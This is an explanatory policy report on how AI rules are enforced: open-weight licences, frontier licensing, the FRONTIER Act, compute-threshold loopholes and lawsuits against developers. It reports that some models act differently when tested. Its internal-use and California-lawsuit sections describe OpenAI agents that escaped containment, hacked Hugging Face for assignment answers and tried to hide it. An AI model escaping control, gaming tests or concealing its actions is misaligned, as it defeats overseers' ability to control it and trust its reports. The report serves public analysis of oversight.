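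Trade-secret law avoids most of the preemption problem, but weights that anyone can download are not secret. The law could help a developer whose unreleased weights were stolen, or one that shared them with a few partners who promised to keep them confidential. Even then, it would not stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently, as *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, points out.

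A model's licence could solve the problem of proving losses, at least against people who signed it, by setting fixed sums for serious breaches, as the DVD licences did. However, American courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the likely harm.

Contracts also work better between two known companies. The legal publisher Fastcase ended its data licence with Alexi, an AI company, and sued it for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. Fastcase claimed that Alexi had used the data in ways the licence did not allow, which Alexi denied. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Alexi asked the court in December 2025 for an emergency order restoring the earlier arrangement. The request suggests that losing the licence harmed Alexi before any judge had ruled on damages. But Alexi depended on Fastcase for data, whereas a company that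 has already downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer.

### The record up to December 2026

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over its terms of use, despite clear evidence of misuse. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit by a developer over the licence on a downloadable model was publicly known. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 concerned stolen keys to a hosted service, not a model licence.

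The closest thing to enforcement of an open-weight licence was a legal notice that a firm acting for Meta sent in 2026 to Heretic, a small open-source project whose software removes refusal training from models. The project took down every Llama derivative in the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Neither side has fully disclosed the legal claims, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*, so the episode doesn't show whether the licence was enforceable. The takedown also removed only the project's own copies.

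Developers may have held off suing because they fear losing, which would show publicly that the terms are unenforceable. Cost alone doesn't explain the lack of lawsuits, since some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. Winning could also help websites enforce their own terms against AI companies. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this is why Google had not sued the companies that copied YouTube videos against its rules.

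Developers also have trouble finding violations. McDuff and colleagues report that tools for tracking whether people obey these licences are severely lacking. Existing software can detect a licensed model in a program, but it is much worse at detecting what the model is used for. Fingerprints in the weights or watermarks in the output might eventually help trace a harmful image to a model, though not necessarily to the person who made the image.

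### What the terms still do

A licence that might fail in court can still influence a large company. Suppose a lawsuit would cost $2 million to defend and switching to another model would cost $50,000. The company should switch if it thinks the chance of a lawsuit is above 2.5%, even if it is certain to win. A hobbyist with no assets and no public product has much less to worry about.

Developers can also put pressure on the sites that host their models. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of Llama. Under American law, a site that removes material after such a request can normally restore it if the uploader objects, unless the claimant sues. Some recipients objected, and Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread. Takedown requests therefore work best against people who don't want to argue, and objecting looks safer each time a developer declines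 to sue.

Licence terms can also shape what people in the field consider acceptable. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor was criticised for releasing a feature built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it. Days later Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, released a model based on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original licence file, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*. Both disputes concerned credit, which outsiders can check by examining a product. Public criticism is less likely to reach someone who uses a model for fraud in private.

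As with hosted models, the terms may discourage careful researchers more than criminals. The Llama 3.2 policy forbids users from removing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley also worry that the terms give policymakers a false sense of security.

### Putting the restrictions in statute

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute binds people who never accepted a licence, and it applies whether or not anyone owns the weights. Elected representatives also have to debate a statute in public, whereas a company can write its licence terms to suit itself. Many of the worst uses, such as making sexual images of children, are already crimes. In May 2025, the Take It Down Act also made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

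A statute can also set a penalty that doesn't depend on the developer's losses. In the earlier example, a $50,000 fine would reduce the break-even probability from 200% to 2%. Even 2% would be hard to achieve when nobody can see what people do with a model at home.

One advantage of private terms is that they can cover more than legislation. The First Amendment prevents American legislatures from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a developer can forbid both in a licence. Henderson and Lemley accept that unenforceable licences would mean a real loss of coverage. However, they point out that a developer can also use its terms to block useful applications, such as medical ones, and has more reason to sue a competitor than a harasser.

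Legislators can also combine the two approaches. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to bind licensees by contract to preserve a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a violation has 96 hours to revoke the licence. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much if the licence is unenforceable. But the Act itself also requires licensees to stop using the model after revocation, so that duty should not depend on copyright in the weights. It may still not cover someone who got a copy elsewhere and never became a licensee.

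Public authorities have already acted without relying on a licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney used California's law against unfair business practices to sue the owners of websites that made fake nude images with modified open models. Because the sites had to be easy for customers to find, they were also easier for investigators to find than someone making the same images at home.

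## Licensing and legal duties for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI licensing requires a developer to get a government's permission before it trains or releases its most capable models. Unlike the licence a developer gives users when it publishes a model, this requirement binds every developer in the country, including those that have not agreed to any terms.

A company that faces only a fine can release a model first, leaving the authorities to find the violation, prove it and collect the money. Under a licensing system, the company has to show that its safeguards work before release, so missing evidence delays the release. Licensing also helps with judgment-proof developers, since a government can refuse permission to a start-up that could never pay for the damage from a disaster.

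Losing a licence can also cost far more than a fine. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. If the developer earns $50 billion a year, half of it from that model, a 90-day suspension would cost about $6.2 billion in revenue. The expected loss would then exceed the gain if the chance of suspension were above about 3%.

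### From trigger to revocation

A licensing scheme needs a test for deciding who has to apply. Regulators can't easily base the test on a model's dangerous abilities, because nobody knows them until the model exists. Most proposals therefore use the amount of computation in training, often combined with the developer's revenue or spending.

The developer then applies for a license, describing the model, its safeguards, the results of the developer's own tests and how it protects the weights from theft. Because the developer knows far more about the model than the regulator does, a good scheme also punishes false statements.

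To check the application, evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities and try to defeat its safeguards. If the regulator is satisfied, it grants the licence with conditions. The conditions might require the company to offer the model only through its own servers, for example, or to restrict the most advanced biology skills to vetted laboratories.

After release, the regulator monitors the company through incident reports, access to records or inspectors on site. A significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, should lead to a new evaluation. If the company breaks the conditions, or the model proves more dangerous than expected, the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence. This works only while the company controls the model, because copies of published weights can't be recalled. If the company plans to publish the weights, evaluators therefore have to assess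 the model's dangers correctly before it does.

### How a dangerous model could pass

Evaluators would have trouble deciding what counts as a pass. A regulator that required systems to have no universal jailbreaks would have licensed none of those whose safeguards the UK AI Security Institute had tested by the end of 2025. It would instead have to accept safeguards that withstand a certain amount of effort, such as seven hours of work by an expert, knowing that a more patient attacker could still get through.

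Testers can also miss an ability because they have only a few weeks to find the best prompts and tools, while users have months. Some models may detect a test and behave better than usual. Others become more capable after approval, when the developer connects them to new software.

Suppose 10 of every 100 models submitted for licensing are too dangerous to release. Evaluators reject 80% of these, but also 10% of the safe ones. They reject eight dangerous models and nine safe ones and approve 83, two of which are dangerous. So 2.4% of licensed models are dangerous, compared with 10% of those submitted. But if the regulator licenses 30 models, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 52%.

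Allowing resubmission makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be approved. If such a model has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, a developer that applies up to three times has a 49% chance of getting it approved. A developer that learns which questions the model failed can also train it to do better on those questions without making it safer. The regulator can reduce these risks by keeping some tests secret and requiring a real change before each new application.

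### From licensing models to licensing evaluators

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for developing them, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

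Political support then faded. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, partly because it applied to models based on their cost and computation rather than their actual risks. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

The idea returned in a different form in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that also covered jobs and cybersecurity. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that House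 Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which became the main frontier AI bill in Congress. Developers would not need a licence for their models, but organisations that evaluate the largest developers would need one from the Commerce Department.

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its duties increase with the size of the developer:

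| Developer | Size, measured over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

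A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering. To register, the company only has to file details about its owners and contacts and pay a fee. Unlike a licensing authority, the department does not assess the model.

The licensed evaluator judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit a large risk if the model is very useful. For example, if officials valued a model's benefits at $100 billion, it would pass despite a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion.

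Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Evaluators would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, so the threat of losing their licence would be their main reason to be careful. Developers would have 14 days to tell the evaluator what they had done or planned to do about each recommendation, but the bill itself sets no penalty for ignoring one. Commerce could make some corrections compulsory through regulations.

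King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far. He argues that licensing evaluators keeps the law flexible, because Congress does not have to write technical standards that will soon be out of date. The disadvantage is that the first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law, even if Commerce licensed an evaluator on the day it finished the rules. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules, very large developers would have a year to hire an evaluator after the first one was licensed, and the first report could take six more months.

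### Stopping a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is much like suspending a licence. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order could then last 90 days and be renewed. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and someone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for ten years. Unlike a regulator that can withhold a licence, the government would have to issue an order to stop a developer.

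Anthropic's rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would make stopping a model harder. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft requires Commerce to ask a federal court for an order and show a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act use the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion that press coverage emphasised. The important difference is that Anthropic's draft leaves the decision to a court.

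Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that it would not be required to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

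Evaluators would certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. They would face that pressure under the FRONTIER Act too, because developers choose their own evaluators. But an evaluator that became too lenient could lose its licence under the Act.

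An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim also thinks its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the court requirement reflects Anthropic's fear of a government that has already targeted it. A power to suspend models could be misused against a company that officials dislike, though that concern doesn't make the rest of the draft stronger. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

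Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, describes a ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The review would probably work like a licence, so this is the only one of the three proposals that would hold back ordinary frontier models until the government was ready. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business.

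The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some models already on sale may meet the first part, especially since the definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to meet it. Developers would need a much clearer test to know what was illegal. When the sponsors announced the bill, it was unclear how many members would support it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

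The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In mid-September, Trahan was still pressing House leaders to act on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the act if it does not pass by early January 2027.

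### The laws already passed

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, but none of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 calculations in training; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds | Presumed "systemic risk" above 10^25 calculations |
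| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect against theft |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
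| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Known action | A complaint about OpenAI; no known fine | None, as it has not started | No known fine |

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project filed a complaint in California accusing OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the group had misread the framework. California's SB 53 mostly holds companies to promises they write themselves, so a company can reduce its legal risk by making those promises vaguer.

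The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three enforcers. It can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses. The Illinois legislature went further than California and New York by passing a bill that requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for the override.

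The fines are small for the biggest companies. The table shows how long a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a plausible figure for one of the leaders in 2026, would take to earn each amount:

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: unregistered for 30 days | $300,000 | 3 minutes |
| SB 53: one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act: one repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
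| FRONTIER Act: no licensed evaluator for 30 days | $30 million | 5 hours |
| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million | 2 days |
| EU AI Act: 3% of revenue | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

A company could commit several violations at once, which would increase the American totals. Even so, defying an emergency order for a month could be profitable if the model brought in more than $10 million a day. The prospect of prison and a court order would probably deter the company's managers more than the fine.

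The same daily fines would hurt a smaller company much more. A developer with just over $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a $1 million daily fine would take more than a fifth of its daily revenue. The European approach avoids this problem by capping fines at a share of revenue.

### Staying below the threshold

Computation is a convenient trigger because developers know how much they are using before they finish a model. However, it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four ways to get more capability from less training:

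- Fine-tuning produced a measurable gain of about 2% once it used roughly 14% as much computation as the original training.
- Reusing an existing model, for example through distillation, can cut the computation needed by up to ten times.
- Expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one can save 20% to 76%.
- Letting a model do 100 to 1,000 times more computation when it answers can make up for about 100 times less in training.

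Suppose training a model from scratch would take 5 × 10^26 calculations. If distillation cut this to 5 × 10^25, the model would fall below the American threshold but remain above the European one. Extra computation for each answer is too expensive for a service with millions of users, but the expense would matter less to a company that used the model only for its own research, or to an attacker with a few important questions.

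The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap by counting fine-tuning and other substantial changes towards the total, but it doesn't clearly count the computation that went into a separate model whose outputs the developer copied. Emergency orders would cover later models trained largely on a restricted model's outputs, but only after the government had identified the original as dangerous.

The bill also lets Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. This works if every company comes to use more computation and most models are harmless. If better methods let developers build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 calculations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

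The spending thresholds leave another gap, since a company that spent $9 billion on AI over three years would not need a licensed evaluator. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published a statement defending the thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork. That is reasonable as long as building a dangerous model requires a large budget. But open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, so a developer that spends less may soon be able to offer capabilities that only a very large one can offer today.

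### Internal use and foreign developers

A licence for release would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself. Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and accidents can happen then too. Axios reports that in 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to find answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing.

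After that incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The Act's July text already covers some internal use of models. It requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months, requires licensed evaluators to assess that use, and allows an emergency order to stop it. California also requires regular summaries, but the EU's rules mainly apply to models that companies put on the European market.

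Inspectors still have to know that an internal model exists. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips could train one on a few thousand of them and leave it out of its reports. Cloud records, chip meters and whistleblowers could help reveal it, so technical controls on computing are also useful to a licensing regime.

A developer cannot easily escape regulation by moving abroad. Both the FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act apply to companies that sell into their markets, so a developer that left California for Singapore would gain little unless it also gave up its American customers. It would also need large numbers of advanced chips, which may require an American export licence. But a foreign developer that publishes its weights may have no American office, revenue or licence to lose. An order to stop releasing the model would depend on the developer's own government, and Americans could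 keep using copies they had already downloaded.

### Would a government really suspend a leading developer?

American nuclear power provides some evidence. Operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978, as Scher notes. In 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

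The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a less reassuring case. In late 2001 the commission's staff suspected dangerous cracks and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of December. The owner objected, and the staff agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over years, and inspectors had been on site throughout. The commission's inspector general concluded that the decision to wait was driven largely by concern about the owner's finances.

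Davis-Besse did not reopen until 2004. The shutdown cost its owner about $600 million, roughly 110 times the commission's $5.45 million fine. Both plants eventually reopened under their existing licences. Suspension was therefore a real threat, unlike permanent revocation, but officials hesitated to use it when the danger was uncertain and the cost of closing was obvious.

AI regulators could hesitate in the same way. In the example at the start, a chance of suspension above about 3% would deter the developer. If the regulator noticed 30% of premature releases but was willing to order a suspension in only one in ten of those cases, the chance would be 3%, and the developer would roughly break even by releasing early.

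When a reactor closes, neighbouring power stations can usually replace its electricity. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces may find it harder to replace an AI model that they have built into their work. A company can make its licence harder to suspend by encouraging that dependence. It might also argue that a shutdown would give China the lead in AI.

Governments can make the threat of a shutdown more credible by limiting what they would shut down. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could stop the public from using a model for hacking without cutting off hospitals. A regulator could also suspend the newest model and leave the previous one running. Requiring critical services to have a second supplier would also help, because they could keep operating if the first supplier's model were suspended.

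### Arguments over licensing

The best argument for licensing is that no later punishment can undo some disasters. A fine after an engineered pandemic would compensate almost nobody, and the company responsible could not pay for the damage. Frontier developers are also few, easy to find, and eager to stay in business. The same was true of DVD manufacturers, and contracts with them worked better than lawsuits against people who copied films at home.

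Critics object that licences protect large companies from competition, and Altman's early support for licensing made some people suspect that this was its purpose. An evaluation programme that cost $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the revenue of a developer earning $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Exempting smaller developers would answer much of the objection but would leave their models unchecked. A better compromise may be for the government to pay for testing when a small company builds a model with unusually dangerous abilities.

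American courts might also object to licensing, because they are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The appeals court in the DeCSS case accepted that computer code can be speech, but it upheld the injunction because the program also had a function, decrypting DVDs. In 1999 a panel of another appeals court ruled that requiring export licences for encryption source code violated the First Amendment, though the full court withdrew that opinion and never decided the question. Requiring a licence to run a paid service is probably easier to defend than requiring one to publish weights, because publishing weights looks more like publishing a text.

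Developers could also challenge the procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose 45 days of sales without an ordinary appeal. The government can reply that a cyberattack might be over before a court ruled. The bill does require notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.

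Another objection is that the tests are too weak to justify the delay. In the earlier example, evaluators wrongly refused nine safe models to stop eight dangerous ones, and two dangerous ones still got through. Licensing might then make matters worse, because customers might think they no longer need their own safeguards. However, a regulator can set conditions that don't depend on predicting a model's abilities, such as protecting the weights, releasing the model to a small group first and being able to withdraw it quickly. These conditions would reduce the harm from a mistaken approval, unless the developer publishes the weights.

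Delaying a useful model also postpones the good it might do, such as helping doctors or repairing security flaws. If the closest open-weight rivals are four to seven months behind, a two-month review would use up between 29% and 50% of the leader's advantage. If reviews always took two months and research continued in the meantime, each release would arrive two months late, but the pace of improvement would stay about the same. A shortage of qualified testers at the regulator would be a more serious problem, because a growing queue could make each delay longer than the last.

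## Lawsuits against AI developers

A licensing authority has to judge a model before anyone knows what harm it will do, whereas a court usually acts after harm has occurred, when there is a victim and a record of what happened. The prospect of a lawsuit can still change what a developer does before release, because a company that expects to pay for harm can save money by preventing it.

Two companies changed their products after families sued them. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued, blaming the chatbot for his death. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the changes.

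### What a plaintiff has to prove

Tort law lets people claim compensation for harm caused by others. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury the law compensates.

Product liability concerns the product more than its maker's conduct. A plaintiff can argue that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn users about a danger. In principle, the maker is liable for a defect no matter how careful it was. But many American courts call a design defective only if a safer one was available at a reasonable cost, so the maker's choices still matter.

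A state attorney general can sue an AI developer without an injured client. Consumer-protection laws cover false claims about safety, and public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. The state can ask for civil penalties and a court order requiring the developer to change its practices. It often doesn't have to trace one person's injury to one failed safeguard, which is the hardest part of many private cases.

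### Known weaknesses and outside misuse

Developers often know that a safeguard is weak because testers have shown them how to get past it. A plaintiff can use the test results as evidence that the developer could have foreseen the harm. The developer will reply that the harm came from someone else's deliberate crime, which can break the chain of legal causation.

American courts generally don't let a careless defendant blame someone else's crime when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that ignores a broken lock, for example, can't put all the blame on the burglar. A developer that builds a filter to stop requests for weapons advice would likewise struggle to argue that such a request was unforeseeable. Its argument would be stronger if the user had spent seven hours disguising the request than if the model had answered a plain question.

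The plaintiff also has to show that better safeguards would have prevented the injury. If the attacker could have jailbroken a competitor's model for less than $100, the developer can argue that a stronger filter would only have led the attacker to use that model instead. Weak safeguards at one company can therefore help protect others from liability. Chat logs may settle which model the attacker used, at least if it was a hosted one.

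Plaintiffs can use a developer's knowledge of a weakness against it, so a developer might prefer not to look for one. However, a court can decide that a reasonable company would have tested the model, in which case ignorance is no defence. The law does less to encourage candour, because plaintiffs can quote executives' public warnings about AI against their companies.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

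In 1947 Judge Learned Hand gave the standard test for reasonable care, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million a year on monitoring that would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion cyberattack from 3% to 1%. The monitoring would prevent $40 million of expected harm a year, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't monitor.

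If a second $20 million system would cut the chance from 1% to 0.8%, it would prevent only $4 million of expected harm, so the law would not require it. A developer can therefore leave a known weakness unfixed without being negligent.

How strongly the law encourages the first system depends on what the developer expects to pay without it. If victims always sue and win, that is 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million a year. The monitoring would remove all of this liability, since a careful company doesn't pay for the attacks that still happen. The incentive shrinks quickly when victims lose some of their cases or the developer has too little money:

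| Situation | Expected damages avoided | Does $20 million of monitoring pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Victims always win and the developer can pay | $60 million | Yes |
| Victims win one case in four | $15 million | No |
| Victims always win, but the developer has only $500 million | $15 million | No |
| Victims win one case in four, and the developer has only $500 million | under $4 million | No |

The last two rows are further examples of the judgment-proof problem. At $10 million per life, damages for 100,000 deaths would take everything from even a developer worth $1 trillion, so it would lose no more if a million people died. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* therefore calls direct liability an ineffective way to regulate such risks.

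### What courts have said about chatbots

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued the most important early ruling, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google. Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the Character.AI app heavily, killed himself. Character.AI argued, among other things, that strict product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge disagreed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

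That distinction suits claims about safeguards, because a missing age check or a failing filter is a design feature. The judge also accepted that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She let Garcia pursue a claim against Google as the maker of a component, which matters to any developer whose model other companies build into their products.

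The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the safeguards were adequate. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. But *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope.

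OpenAI faces many similar cases. In February 2026 a California judge grouped at least nine of them to be managed together in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. If the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail, though negligence claims could continue. OpenAI may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That law is hard to apply to a chatbot, whose answers are not other people's posts.

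Causation is the main dispute in several cases. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over his death. OpenAI says that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had shown signs of suicide risk for years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Those warnings could help OpenAI by suggesting that a safeguard was working, but they could also help his parents by suggesting that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger many times while the conversations continued.

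In another case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument about outside misuse is strongest here because the gunman was not OpenAI's employee or agent.

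A company has much less excuse once someone has told it about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend, who she said would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account a day earlier. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs within days. The woman's lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months, while OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation. The order did not settle this dispute, but it strengthened a safeguard before any further harm.

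### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing the models, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

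Nobody outside OpenAI misused these models, so the company cannot argue that a criminal user broke the causal chain. The attack also looks foreseeable because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about secure testing were misleading and that its conduct is a public nuisance.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most of the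 industry did not have them either.

The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty escapes would cost $200,000, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every two minutes. If the court counted a million misled customers, the total would be $2.5 billion. California courts have counted large numbers of violations before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

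The lawsuit may also force OpenAI to reveal more. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to produce documents and its staff to testify under oath. Other developers, insurers and legislators could learn from what OpenAI discloses, even if the case settles.

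### Attempts to stop development

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same court, seeking far more than the state later did. They want an order barring the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They allege public nuisance and violations of California's law against unfair business practices, citing recent attacks by AI agents and warnings from the companies' own leaders as evidence.

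The nonprofits have a harder case than the state. A private plaintiff can sue under the unfair-practices law only if it has lost money or property. To sue over a public nuisance, it must have suffered an injury that the general public did not. A judge may also hesitate to stop a whole industry while Congress is considering how to regulate it. An order to test models on better-isolated computers would be much easier to write and supervise.

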